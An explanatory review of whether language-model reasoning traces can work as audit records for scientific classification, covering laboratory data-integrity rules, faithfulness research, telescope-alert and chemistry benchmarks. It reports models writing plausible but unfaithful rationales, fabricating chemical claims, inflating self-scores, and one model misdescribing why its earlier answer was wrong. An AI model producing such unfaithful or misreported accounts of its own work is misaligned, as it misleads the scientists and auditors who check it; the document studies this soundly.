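# Reasoning traces as audit records for AI classifications in science

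## What a reasoning trace is and what an audit record must do

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, writes before it gives its final answer. Scientists now use language models to classify material, for example to decide whether a new point of light in a telescope image is an exploding star or whether a paper belongs in a review. Older classifiers returned a class and perhaps a number. A language model can also return several paragraphs of reasons, which some researchers think outsiders can audit. In *Reasoning4Sciences*, a survey of reasoning models across 28 disciplines, Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues (2026) call the step-by-step text a major advantage because it makes the models' decisions easier to audit. They also concede that some of the written steps do not reflect the model's internal computation. Whether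 a trace can serve as a record of how the model reached a classification depends on how the model produces the trace and on what people need the record for.

### How the label, the trace and the rationale come about

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given all the text so far. Software then picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Bassan, Amberg and colleagues (2026) stress in *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* that statistical likelihood, not factual correctness, guides this process. This choice is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different text on a second run. Often only the wording differs, but a single different token can change the rest of the sentence and sometimes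 the conclusion.

Suppose an astronomer sends a model an image and asks it to choose between "supernova", "variable star" and "artefact". A reasoning model, which is trained to write out intermediate steps, first writes those steps in a reasoning trace, which special markers separate from the rest of the output. It then gives the user a label, the class it assigns to the image. The answer may also include a stated rationale, a justification of the label that can differ from the trace. All three can appear on one screen and are easy to confuse.

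Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, keep them apart in their notation, with *x* for the input, *r* for the reasoning and *y* for the answer. Adding *e* for a stated rationale that follows the label, the order of generation is:

p(r, y, e | x) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) · p(e | x, r, y)

In this formula, the trace depends on the input, the label depends on the input and the trace, and the rationale depends on all three. The middle factor matters most for auditing. It allows the label to depend on the trace, but it also allows the label to depend on the input alone, in which case the trace has no effect on the label. The last factor is less ambiguous, because a rationale written after the label cannot have caused it. If a system's prompt asks for the label first and the explanation second, none of the reasons in the explanation can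 have caused the label.

Bassan and colleagues therefore warn that fluent step-by-step explanations are often rationalisations after the fact. The formula shows only that this is possible, and experiments are needed to determine how often it happens for a given model and task.

### What an audit record is for

An audit record is a saved document that lets someone else check later how a result was produced and who is responsible for it. Reviewers who weren't present use it to check the work, and other groups need it to repeat the procedure. If the result turns out to be wrong, the record helps people find the faulty step and correct other results that relied on that step. If the error did damage, the record identifies someone who can explain the result.

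Laboratories under government inspection have had to define what an audit record must do. The UK's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), says its record-keeping rules are meant to provide confidence in the data and make it possible to reconstruct activities. Its *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018) sets five criteria, known as ALCOA: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. A longer version, ALCOA+, adds complete, consistent, enduring and available, though MHRA expects the same of laboratories under either acronym. WHO's *Guideline on data integrity* (2021) puts all nine in one list. These criteria provide a worked-out standard for judging a reasoning trace, although they don't bind astronomers.

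| Criterion | What it asks of data | What it would take for a reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | A link to the person who generated the data, or to the source if a machine did | The name of whoever ran the model and the exact model version, kept with the text |
| Legible | Readable and permanent | Stored text that nobody can quietly overwrite |
| Contemporaneous | A record made at the time of the activity | The text from the run itself; an explanation requested a week later fails |
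| Original | The first capture, or a verified true copy | The trace as generated; a summary of it fails |
| Accurate | Correct data | Unclear: correct about the object, or about the model? |
| Complete | The whole set | Every run, including the ones whose label nobody liked |

Careful storage can meet most of the requirements in the right-hand column, but much of the required information is not in the trace. MHRA gives the example of the number 3.5, which is meaningless without the context that it is 3.5 mg of sodium chloride from batch 1234, weighed by J Smith on 1 July 2014. The word "supernova" in a spreadsheet also needs context, and a page of reasoning beside it does not supply the classifier's name or the date. The software around the model records those details in an execution log.

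In the last row, MHRA wants repeated data processing to stay visible when someone has changed the settings between attempts, so that nobody can keep adjusting them until they get a more desirable result. Rerunning is more tempting with a language model, because the same prompt may give a different label the second time. If an astronomer reruns a prompt and keeps only the last trace, the record is readable and original but misleading, because it omits the earlier runs.

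Accuracy is the difficult requirement, because a trace describes both the object and the route from the object to the label. Laboratory scribes are a partial precedent. MHRA allows a second person to record what an operator does when the operator cannot stop to write, for example in a sterile room. The record must identify both people, and the operator should countersign it wherever possible. This arrangement works because the scribe can see what the operator does. A reasoning trace has no independent observer, because the same process generates the label and the account of the label. A countersignature from the model would also be generated text.

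A laboratory can keep a flawless record of a wrong result. The MHRA says its guidance addresses data integrity, not data quality, because the controls for integrity do not guarantee quality.

### Four properties of an explanation

Research on AI explanations has names for these two senses of "accurate". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper predates today's reasoning models, but it describes a similar case, in which a separate component learns from human-written explanations to produce text justifying a model's decision. The component learns to write plausible explanations, but nothing in its training ties them to how the model decided.

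Jacovi and Goldberg's strictest advice is to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. They rate its plausibility instead. Showing that people work better with the explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

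They also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs, rather than as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates a more complicated process, so it loses information and will not match that process on some inputs.

Groundedness and completeness also matter for a scientific record. An explanation is grounded if its factual claims are true of the material classified or of the source cited. Bassan and colleagues list something close to this, "faithfulness to cited sources", among the metrics for language models in toxicology. They use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with a source, rather than agreement with the model's own process. An explanation is complete if it mentions every factor that decided the answer. In the laboratory criteria, "complete" instead describes the set of records that someone kept.

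An invented telescope alert shows how much these four can differ. A survey telescope finds a new point of light and sends out one image with a line of text that gives the observing programme as "SN-followup" and the field number as 1897. A model labels the object a supernova, and later observations confirm it. Suppose we also know exactly what decided the label, which nobody could know about a real model. The label came from the programme name, in which SN stands for supernova, and from a misreading of the field number as 1987, the year of a very famous supernova. The image had no effect. The example is exaggerated, but Bassan and colleagues describe a real tendency of language models to rely on keywords and familiar phrasings, which researchers call shortcut learning.

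Here are four explanations that the model might have given.

- "The source lies in the outer arm of a spiral galaxy and has brightened over three nights." This is plausible and nothing else. The image shows no galaxy, the alert covers one night, and neither claim had anything to do with the label.
- "The field number is 1987." This is faithful as far as it goes, since the misread number did help to decide the label. It is also false, no astronomer would accept it as a reason, and it leaves out the programme name.
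- "The image is square and the sky background is even." Both claims are true of the image, so the explanation is grounded. It convinces nobody and mentions nothing that mattered.
- A list of thirty items, among them the programme name, the field number and a galaxy that is not there, ending with the statement that the label rests on the border of the image. Every deciding factor appears somewhere, so the list is complete. It misstates what those factors did, it contains a falsehood, and a reader would put it down baffled.

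The label is right in all four cases. An astronomer looking at the alert could notice the missing galaxy within a minute, but she could not tell from the text alone that the programme name had determined the label. She would be most inclined to accept the first explanation, which is also the most misleading.

### Four questions, and what would answer them

Someone checking an AI classification therefore needs to find out whether the label is right, whether the stated claims are true of the material, whether the stated reasons produced the label, and whether the run can be reconstructed. Answering one of these questions rarely answers another.

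People can check whether a label is right without an explanation, by comparing it with an independent reference such as a later spectrum, a laboratory test or the judgment of several experts. They test a classifier as a whole the same way, by comparing many labels with such references and counting the errors. PIC/S, an international association of inspectorates, calls for this kind of test in *Annex 22*, its draft guideline on AI in medicines manufacturing. The test uses verified labels and measures such as sensitivity and specificity.

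To find out whether the claims in a trace are true, someone has to check each one against the image, molecule or paper. A trace is most clearly useful here, because a person can check its statements without access to the model.

Testing whether the stated reasons produced the label requires experiments on the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe one family of such experiments, called erasure, in which a tester deletes the part of the input that the explanation names as important and checks whether the decision changes. In the invented alert, a tester could blank out the patch of sky where the first explanation puts a galaxy. The label would stay the same, which is strong evidence against that explanation. But erasure assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently. If the programme name and the misread field number were each enough to produce the label, deleting either one alone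 would change nothing, and the tester would wrongly conclude that neither had affected the label.

Hase and Potts instead measure whether a trace helps predict the model's behaviour. They give a second model the original input, the trace and the answer, and ask it to predict what the first model will answer when the input changes. They then compare its success with that of a predictor that was not given the trace. A trace is informative about the model's behaviour if it improves the prediction and misleading if it makes the prediction worse. The measure does not assess whether the reasons are good. A trace that gives the programme name as the reason for a label would score well, but an astronomer should still reject the label. The main reason to doubt that traces are informative is that, in tests with planted cues, models often leave out a cue that changed their answer.

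Reconstructing a classification requires the exact input, the model version, the settings and the output. A log can record all of these, but a reasoning trace generally does not.

Separating the question of whether a trace's claims are true from the question of what produced the label makes a disagreement in the literature easier to judge. Ferdinan and colleagues hold that an imperfect explanation is better than none, especially in high-stakes fields, because it makes auditing possible. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and believes that the attached explanation shows how the model reached it. Ferdinan and colleagues are right about checking whether claims are true, since nobody can catch a false statement that the model never wrote down. Jacovi and Goldberg have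 the better argument about what produced the label, because a judge with no explanation at least knows that she doesn't know how the model reached its prediction. Ferdinan and colleagues come partway to this view when they call validation by human experts crucial.

### Who answers for the label

According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), accountability requires identifiable actors, a way for others to question them and hold them responsible, and the possibility of consequences, all supported by records. A reasoning trace can be one of these records, but it cannot meet the other requirements. A person can ask the model why it chose "supernova", but the reply is new text produced under a new prompt, and nothing happens to the model if the reply is false.

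The laboratory rules make people responsible for records. MHRA defines an audit trail as covering the "who, what, when and why" of each action on a record, where the "why" is the reason for creating, changing or deleting an entry. The system should tie every change to the person who made it, and a correction must leave the original entry visible. Reviewers date and sign their reviews and state whether they found problems. A reasoning trace does not show an inspector why a scientist accepted the AI's label, although it can look like the "why" for that label. WHO makes senior management accountable for the systems that protect the data, and Bassan and colleagues leave final judgement in toxicology with human experts.

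The draft Annex 22 goes further for medicines manufacturing. It would exclude language models from critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Only models that give identical outputs for identical inputs could be used in such applications. In non-critical uses, qualified staff would always be responsible for ensuring that the output is suitable. Under the draft, testers of critical classifiers should record which features of the data contributed to a decision, using techniques that estimate each feature's influence, and review whether those features were appropriate. The draft does not list a justification in the model's own words among its methods.

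These rules may loosen. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) consulted on the draft in 2025 and found some support for allowing generative AI, according to *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop*, its announcement of a summer 2026 meeting to gather expert evidence. Minutes of a June 2026 meeting (EMA, 2026) give early 2027 as the planned publication date, and the draft is not binding until then.

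## Telescope alerts: explanations rated by astronomers and by the models themselves

Astronomers who search for exploding stars photograph the same patches of sky repeatedly. Software subtracts an older reference image of each patch from the new one, which cancels out stars that have not changed. The resulting difference image should show only what has appeared, vanished, brightened or faded, but it also contains many artefacts. Cosmic rays leave streaks on the detector, bright stars produce spikes of light across the frame, and slightly misaligned images leave a white blob next to a black one. Astronomers call these artefacts "bogus" and have to separate them from the real events, known as transients, before anyone uses telescope time to investigate them.

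Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), image classifiers that learn from large sets of labelled pictures, commonly classify telescope alerts with more than 98% accuracy. But a CNN often returns only a number, with no explanation of why one candidate scored high and another low. *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models* (Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues, 2025) tests a language model instead, because it could describe each candidate in words that an astronomer can check.

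### Fifteen worked examples per survey

Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that accepts images, classified about 7,200 candidates from three surveys, Pan-STARRS, MeerLICHT and ATLAS. The prompt contained an instruction to act as an experienced astrophysicist, the classification criteria and 15 worked examples for each survey. Under the criteria, for example, a real source is round and may be negative in the difference image but never in the new or reference image. Each worked example included the three images, the correct class and an explanation by expert astronomers. For every candidate, Gemini returned a class, a few sentences of explanation and a score for how interesting the candidate was for follow-up observations.

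Accuracy was 91.9% on ATLAS, 93.4% on MeerLICHT and 94.1% on Pan-STARRS. On MeerLICHT the model found 98.7% of the real sources, though about one in eight of the candidates it called real were artefacts. Cutting the number of examples from 15 to 12 lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, and cutting it to three lowered accuracy by about seven points.

Stoppa and colleagues then asked 12 professional astronomers to rate the explanations for 200 randomly chosen MeerLICHT candidates. On their scale, 0 meant a complete hallucination, 3 meant a mostly correct text with some errors, and 5 meant a perfectly coherent description. The mean rating was above 4. The astronomers agreed completely on about 120 of the 200 and typically differed by less than a point on the rest.

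This is good evidence of groundedness, because the raters compared the text with the three images and usually found that it matched, although reading the text may have influenced what they saw in the images. The paper also reports higher ratings for explanations of correct labels than of wrong ones. That comparison rests on few cases, because a random 200 from a set with 93.4% accuracy would contain only about 13 wrong labels.

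The ratings are much weaker evidence of why Gemini chose a label. Gemini was prompted to give the classification first and then an explanation "detailing your thought process and observations". The worked examples follow the same order. If Gemini kept to this format, it wrote each explanation after the label, so the explanation could not have caused the label.

Speed and cost are also problems. Stoppa and colleagues expect the Vera C. Rubin Observatory to produce about ten million alerts a night, and a large language model takes seconds to process an image that a CNN can process in milliseconds. One remedy they suggest is to have a CNN screen every alert and use the language model only for interesting or ambiguous cases. The explanation attached to an alert would then come from a different model than the one that first selected it.

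After classifying the images, Gemini graded its own explanations in a separate step, using the astronomers' scale. Low scores were concentrated among the wrong labels, both in the 200 rated cases and across the whole MeerLICHT set. Stoppa and colleagues reviewed the low-scoring cases, added a few of the hard ones to the worked examples and ran the classification again, which raised accuracy from 93.4% to about 96.7%. They don't describe a held-out test set, so part of the gain may come from choosing examples that suited the images used to measure it. Even so, a score that points to likely errors is useful to someone with thousands of candidates to check.

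### Five classes instead of two

In May 2026, *AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a harder task, classifying 1,500 alerts from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey of the northern sky. Some models ran with thinking mode both on and off, which made 13 configurations in all. Each alert came with the usual three images and 19 items of metadata, such as the brightness of the source and the number of earlier detections at that position. The five possible classes were supernova, variable star, asteroid, active galactic nucleus (AGN, the flickering centre of a galaxy whose black hole is swallowing gas) and bogus, with 300 alerts in each.

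The model answered in three parts. In Part A it restated six items of metadata. In Part B it wrote a rationale covering the key evidence, a leading interpretation and an analysis of alternatives, and scored each of these itself from 0 to 5. In Part C it classified the alert in stages, deciding first whether it showed an artefact or a real object, then whether the object was in the solar system or beyond it, and finally what type of object it was.

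All 13 configurations got Part A right every time, but the best, Claude Opus 4.7 with thinking on, reached only 60.6% on the full five-way classification, followed by GPT-5.4 with 51.1% and Kimi K2.5 with 49.3%. Every configuration recognised fewer than 8% of the AGN, and the four most accurate configurations classified more than 90% of the AGN as variable stars.

Chen and colleagues conclude from the perfect Part A results that the later errors lie in scientific logic and that misread input cannot explain them. Part A supports this for the metadata, but it contains no question about the images. In one answer that the paper prints in full, Gemini 2.5 Flash copies all six numbers correctly but first describes a source as absent from the reference image and a few lines later as "already present in the reference".

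The benchmark's reference labels come from ALeRCE, one of the services, known as brokers, that receive and sort the stream of alerts. *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (2026) describes ALeRCE's image classifier as a CNN, so Claude's accuracy of 60.6% means that it agreed with a neural network on 60.6% of the alerts. Chen and colleagues picked alerts that the network had classified with high probability, but the probabilities were lowest for AGN, at around 0.87, and some of the disagreement about AGN may come from the network's errors.

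Stoppa and colleagues had more reliable labels, because expert astronomers had assigned them to the MeerLICHT candidates by hand. Another way to check a label is to compare it with one from a second classifier that works differently. *A Pilot Study to Verify the RR Lyrae Candidates* (2026) does this for 40 early alerts from the Rubin Observatory, listing the class from a trial version of ALeRCE's classifier beside the class from Lasair, a broker that matches alerts against existing catalogues.

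The human baseline comes from only five astronomers, who classified the same 15 alerts (the class counts in the paper add up to 16). They could answer "Don't Know" and did so in 8 of 75 responses. If those count as wrong, the astronomers matched ALeRCE 30.7% of the time, with individual scores from two to seven. Chen and colleagues write that frontier models can exceed human accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.7 with thinking scored eight, only one more than the best astronomer. When experts with decades of experience match the reference this rarely, it is at least as likely that a single set of small images doesn't contain enough information to determine the class, or that some of the reference labels are wrong, as that the experts erred.

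### Self-scores that stop tracking errors

Eleven of the 13 configurations gave at least 90% of their own rationales a passing average of 4 or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all of its rationales but got 41.9% of the labels right. The two Claude configurations were the strictest, passing about two thirds of their rationales.

Chen and colleagues call the match between self-scores and correctness "honesty". "Calibration" is a better word, since a score can be badly calibrated without any deceit. They found that more accurate models gave themselves lower scores on average. Along the line they fitted through the 13 runs, one extra point of self-score went with about 31 points less accuracy. The relationship is loose, and the runs come from only five model families, with both Claude runs at one end. It is also of little use to an astronomer who has one model and wants to know which of tonight's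 labels to doubt, because she needs scores that are lower on the wrong labels than on the right ones.

Chen and colleagues also tested this by splitting each model's alerts at an average self-score of 4. The table gives results for the five configurations they later asked to try again.

| Configuration | Accuracy, all alerts | Alerts self-scored below 4 | Accuracy at 4 or above | Accuracy below 4 | Accuracy on 35 retried alerts, first and second attempt |
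|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, thinking | 60.6% | 498 | 60.7% | 60.4% | 51.4%, then 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no thinking | 48.9% | 494 | 53.5% | 39.5% | 37.1%, then 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 51.1% | 118 | 51.9% | 41.5% | 45.7%, then 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4, no thinking | 43.7% | 36 | 44.1% | 27.8% | 28.6%, then 31.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 36.3% | 83 | 36.8% | 27.7% | 17.1%, then 17.1% |

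Claude without thinking had the most informative self-scores of all 13, but they correlated only weakly with correctness (0.25, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless). Turning thinking on raised Claude's accuracy by 11.7 points but cut the correlation to 0.05, so its low-scored labels were right about as often as its high-scored ones.

With thinking on, Claude's self-scores no longer had much to do with whether the label was right. Chen and colleagues attribute this to uniformly high scores in that mode, but by their own numbers Claude still scored 498 alerts below 4, almost exactly as many as without thinking, and the average score was the same. Someone who had tested the self-scores with thinking off and then turned it on for better accuracy would have lost the warning signal without any visible change in the scores.

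Self-scores worked for Stoppa and colleagues but much less well in AstroAlertBench. Stoppa and colleagues' task had two classes and few errors, and Gemini scored a finished answer in a separate step. In AstroAlertBench, the model produces its self-scores together with the rationale, before the final label, and is told to grade its reasoning rather than its confidence in the class. Any of these differences could explain the gap, but nobody has varied them one at a time.

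Other ways of getting a usable score from a model have not worked much better. Tanoglidis, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See Dwarf Galaxies the Way We Do?*, gave GPT-5-mini 43,677 candidate dwarf galaxies that citizen volunteers had already voted on. The model labelled 12,599 of them as dwarf galaxies but gave a "High" confidence rating to only 135, too few to help anyone choose what to observe next. So they ran the model ten times on each of 4,000 candidates and counted how often it labelled the candidate a dwarf. This count tracked the volunteers' votes on average, but it was a poor guide to any single candidate, because candidates with the same count had anywhere from very few to very many volunteer votes.

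### Second attempts, and one set of facts for two labels

For the retry experiment, Chen and colleagues took 35 alerts per configuration on which the model had scored itself below 4. They showed the model its first answer, without revealing whether it was right, and asked for a new one. Claude corrected 10 wrong labels with thinking and 15 without, and it didn't change any right labels to wrong ones in either mode. GPT-5.4 corrected six labels with thinking and four without, and changed three from right to wrong in each mode. Gemini 2.5 Flash neither corrected any wrong labels nor changed any right ones to wrong, but its average self-score rose by 0.43 points, more than any other model's.

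The Claude result is impressive, but each model had a different set of 35 alerts, and the experiment has no comparison group in which a model answered twice without seeing the first attempt. The text of the answers is more troubling than the counts for anyone who wants to keep the rationale as a record.

In one example from the paper, Claude, run without thinking, first labelled an alert an AGN. It took nine detections over 19 days as typical of an AGN, and a distance of 1.5 arcseconds from a catalogued source as close to the centre of a galaxy. On the second attempt, it labelled the same alert a supernova, in agreement with ALeRCE. It now called the nine detections over 19 days "fully compatible" with a supernova and took the 1.5 arcseconds to place the event away from the galaxy's centre. Both answers give the correct numbers and read like competent astronomy. Claude gave the first rationale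 scores of 4, 3 and 4, and the second 4, 4 and 4.

An astronomer who saw only one of the two answers would find little to object to. In the second, the model also explained its earlier mistake, writing that the first answer "under-weighted the offset". Chen and colleagues did not test this claim about what happened inside the model on an earlier run. The first answer had in fact discussed the offset and counted it in favour of an AGN. The MHRA's demand that repeated processing stay visible applies here, since a file holding only the final rationale would hide that the same evidence had supported a different label.

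### Human grades beside the model's own

Chen and colleagues also compared self-scores with grades from five astronomers, but only for one alert, which they chose because it was difficult and the models' answers varied widely. The object was an asteroid, according to ALeRCE. Across the 12 configurations with usable scores, the human grades and self-scores had almost no correlation (−0.02).

The individual answers are more instructive than the correlation. Claude with thinking produced an explanation that the telescope had covered this position 1,489 times and detected something only once, which is consistent with an object passing through. The astronomers rated this explanation 4.6, and the model rated it 4.0. Qwen3.5-35B, a smaller model from Alibaba, produced an explanation that the source was a variable star visible in both the new and the reference image, but the reference image shows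 nothing there. The astronomers rated that explanation 2.8, and the model rated it 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash's self-contradictory explanation, described above, received 2.2 from the astronomers and 3.5 from the model. A person with the images could catch either error quickly.

One senior astronomer also marked up the rationales passage by passage, judging 44% of the text on alternative explanations fully correct, compared with 23% of the text on the leading interpretation. Chen and colleagues infer that models reason more defensibly when a prompt forces them to consider alternatives. The difference could also arise because, when a model picks the wrong class, the right one is often among its alternatives, and what the model writes about that class is more likely to be true. Results from one alert cannot distinguish between these explanations.

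### From a fitting description to the cause of the label

An explanation can fit the image without giving the cause of the label, so high ratings don't make it a trustworthy record of the decision. Models can also give correct answers with invalid reasons, as a study of another kind of astronomical data shows. In *A systematic evaluation of vision-language models for observational astronomical reasoning tasks*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2026) asked six models about spectra, which show how much light an object emits at each wavelength. An expert read the stated reasons for 200 correct answers and found physically invalid reasoning in 26% on average, from about 14% for Gemini 3 Pro to 34% for Grok-4. With one reader and only about 33 answers per model, the ranking is uncertain, but the overall rate is hard to dismiss.

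One question was whether two hydrogen lines both appeared in a spectrum. For a very distant quasar, the right answer was no, because the expansion of the universe had shifted both lines out of the telescope's range. GPT-5.2 also answered no, but it had mistaken a carbon peak for one of the lines and found only the other missing.

Ren and colleagues asked their expert to judge whether each explanation was physically sound, whether it fitted the data and whether it was "causally responsible for the correct decision". An expert can judge the first two by reading. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgement in tests of faithfulness applies to the third, and the prompt makes the problem worse by asking for the answer before the reason. The 26% is best read as the share of explanations that were unsound; the other 74% were sound, but their part in the decisions is unknown.

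AstroAlertBench puts the rationale before the label, which is the better order because the rationale could then have influenced the label. But the leading interpretation tends to open by naming the class, and the rest may only defend that choice. Models with thinking on also produce a lot of text before the rationale. In one GPT-5.4 run that Chen and colleagues reproduce, 4,358 tokens of reasoning came before a 409-token answer. The self-scores and the astronomers' grades cover only the answer, although most of the text that might have influenced the label is in the reasoning.

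Ren and colleagues ran something close to the erasure tests that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, though for a different purpose. They gave three models tables of brightness measurements for 142 simulated objects, then scrambled the measurement times. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 74.6% to 68.3%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 52.8% to 40.1%. Both models' accuracy therefore depended partly on the order of events, although Gemini kept most of its accuracy without it. If Gemini had justified its labels by citing a slow rise and fall in brightness, this result would be a reason to doubt that the labels always depended on that pattern. Rating the text of the explanations could not have revealed this problem. Neither Stoppa and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report a comparable test on their images, such as painting out the host galaxy that an explanation mentions.

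### When the model changes

Tests like these require access to the model that produced the label, and that access may not last. About six months after their first experiment, Stoppa and colleagues repeated it on MeerLICHT through the same Google service, which by then ran an updated version of the model. They used five new sets of 15 examples and ran each set five times. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.03 percentage points between runs with the same examples and 0.23 points between sets. They conclude that the method is stable and withstands moderate model updates.

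That seems right for the method as a whole, and the update even raised accuracy from 93.4% to 96.2%. This gain of 2.8 points is nearly as large as the 3.3 points from adding hard cases to the examples. The same figures look worse for the record of an individual candidate, though. With about 3,200 candidates, at least 90 or so labels must have changed, and a user who asked the updated model to explain an old label might have got a persuasive case for a label that the model no longer gave. The repeat covered only the labels. The astronomers rated explanations from the old version, and no one has rated those from the new one.

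Stoppa and colleagues conclude that anyone who relies on a commercial model should plan to revalidate it regularly, because it can change while its name stays the same. Their methods list the original model as gemini-1.5-pro-002 but the one used in the repeat only as gemini-1.5-pro. Google offers some names that automatically switch to the newest stable version, according to Google Cloud's *model versions*, so a record needs the full version number to identify which model ran.

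Even the full version number does not keep the model available. Google retired gemini-1.5-pro-002 on 24 September 2025, two weeks before the paper appeared in *Nature Astronomy*, and retired models are no longer accessible, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle*. The images, worked examples and astronomers' ratings remain public, so anyone can still check whether an explanation fits its image, but nobody outside Google can now alter an image and test whether the model's label changes.

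The Gemini models in AstroAlertBench, 2.5 Pro and Flash, will also be retired, on 16 October 2026 according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep, avoid this problem but are less accurate. The best of them in AstroAlertBench, Kimi K2.5, scored 11 points lower than Claude.

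## Molecules: checking each claim in the trace against the structure

Chemical structures leave less room for disagreement than small, noisy astronomical images. If a trace claims that a molecule contains a carboxylic acid, software can search the structure for one, so researchers can check such claims in thousands of traces without asking an expert to read them. Most experiments of this kind ask a model to write a molecule or a description instead of choosing a class, so they provide limited evidence about classification.

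### Aspirin as a line of text

Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES. Aspirin is `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`. Each letter stands for an atom, C for carbon and O for oxygen, and the notation leaves out most hydrogen atoms. An equals sign marks a double bond, parentheses enclose a branch, and the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close a ring. Lowercase letters mean the ring is aromatic, like benzene's.

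A functional group is a small set of atoms that gives a molecule characteristic reactions. The `C(=O)O` at the right-hand end of aspirin is a carboxylic acid, which makes the molecule acidic. The `CC(=O)O` at the left-hand end, where it joins the ring, is an ester. An amine is a group built around a nitrogen atom, and aspirin contains no nitrogen. If a trace includes the claim that aspirin's amine makes it basic, a program can show that aspirin has no amine.

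To do so, the program turns the line of text into a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as connections, and searches it for a pattern. The pattern for a carboxylic acid is a carbon with a double bond to one oxygen and a single bond to another oxygen that carries a hydrogen. The search is exact, but people have to write the patterns. A loose pattern for alcohols, such as any oxygen that carries a hydrogen, would find an alcohol in aspirin's acid group, which chemists don't count as one. Software packages also differ in which rings they count as aromatic. Once the definitions are fixed, the program gives the same result every time.

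### How to find a fabrication

In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) used this kind of search to check the traces of four open models. Three of them, Chem-R, ChemDFM-R and ether0, specialise in chemistry, and the fourth is a small general-purpose version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 16,107 questions across twelve tasks. In one task, the model reads a description of a molecule and writes its SMILES, and in another it does the reverse. In a third, retrosynthesis, it identifies ingredients a chemist could combine to make a given product. In the other nine, it produces a molecule that meets an instruction, such as adding a group or improving a property.

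The checker first separates the trace from the answer. A library of rules then finds every explicit mention of a functional group, ring system or class of molecule, including synonyms. In the description-to-molecule task, the rules skip groups that the trace mentions only as part of a starting material, because a reaction may have removed them.

Next, the software looks for each claimed group in every source that could justify the claim. For the description-to-molecule task, the sources are the description, the molecule the model proposed and the correct molecule. For the molecule-to-description task, the only source is the molecule in the question. A claim is a fabrication if the group appears in none of the sources for that task.

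The checker scores each trace by its share of unsupported claims, *u*:

u = 1 − (supported claims ÷ all claims)

score = min(100, κ · u)

The constant κ is 75 for description-to-molecule and 60 for the other tasks. A description-to-molecule trace that names four groups, one of them fabricated, has u = 0.25 and a score of about 19. A trace is "clean" if its score is 0.

This definition is lenient. If a model's trace wrongly claims that the molecule has an ester and its answer also includes one, the claim matches the answer and the checker doesn't flag it. The checker also misses anything phrased in words outside its library, and it can't assess an argument about why a reaction happens. One of the paper's authors reviewed 257 extracted claims without knowing which model had produced each one or what the checker's result was, and confirmed that 249 were real claims. Nobody counted the claims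 that the rules had missed.

### Right molecules with false reasons

All four models regularly fabricated claims, and even the best invented about one in seven of the groups it claimed. Li and colleagues report how often fabrications and correct answers occurred together for Chem-R on the 3,300 description-to-molecule questions. The row for wrong answers is calculated by subtraction from their rounded figures.

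| Chem-R, description to molecule | Clean trace | At least one fabrication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct molecule | 28% | 13% | 41% |
| Wrong molecule | 37% | 22% | 59% |
| Total | 65% | 35% | 100% |

Chem-R got 41% of the molecules right. For 13% of all molecules, the answer was right but the trace contained a fabrication, so nearly a third (32%) of the correct answers came with at least one false reason. The leniency of the definition hardly matters here, because a correct answer is the same molecule as the reference, so the fabricated group is missing from the model's own answer. In one example, Chem-R's trace describes nitrogen atoms, but its correct answer contains no nitrogen.

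A third of the correct answers had traces containing a false claim that a chemist should strike out. They were badly justified only in that sense, since some of these traces may also have contained several true claims. A trace in which the rules found no fabrication isn't necessarily a good justification either.

The table also shows that the check is a weak predictor of whether the answer is right. Chem-R's molecule was right 43% of the time when the trace was clean (28 out of 65) and 37% of the time when the trace contained a fabrication (13 out of 35). A chemist who used the checker to decide which molecules to trust would do barely better than one who ignored it.

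### Expert readers of ether0, a year earlier

Before this kind of automatic check, chemists judged traces by reading them. In June 2025, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues introduced ether0, one of the four models above, in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*. They trained it mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. With minor exceptions, they rewarded ether0 for correct answers in the right format, not for the content of its traces.

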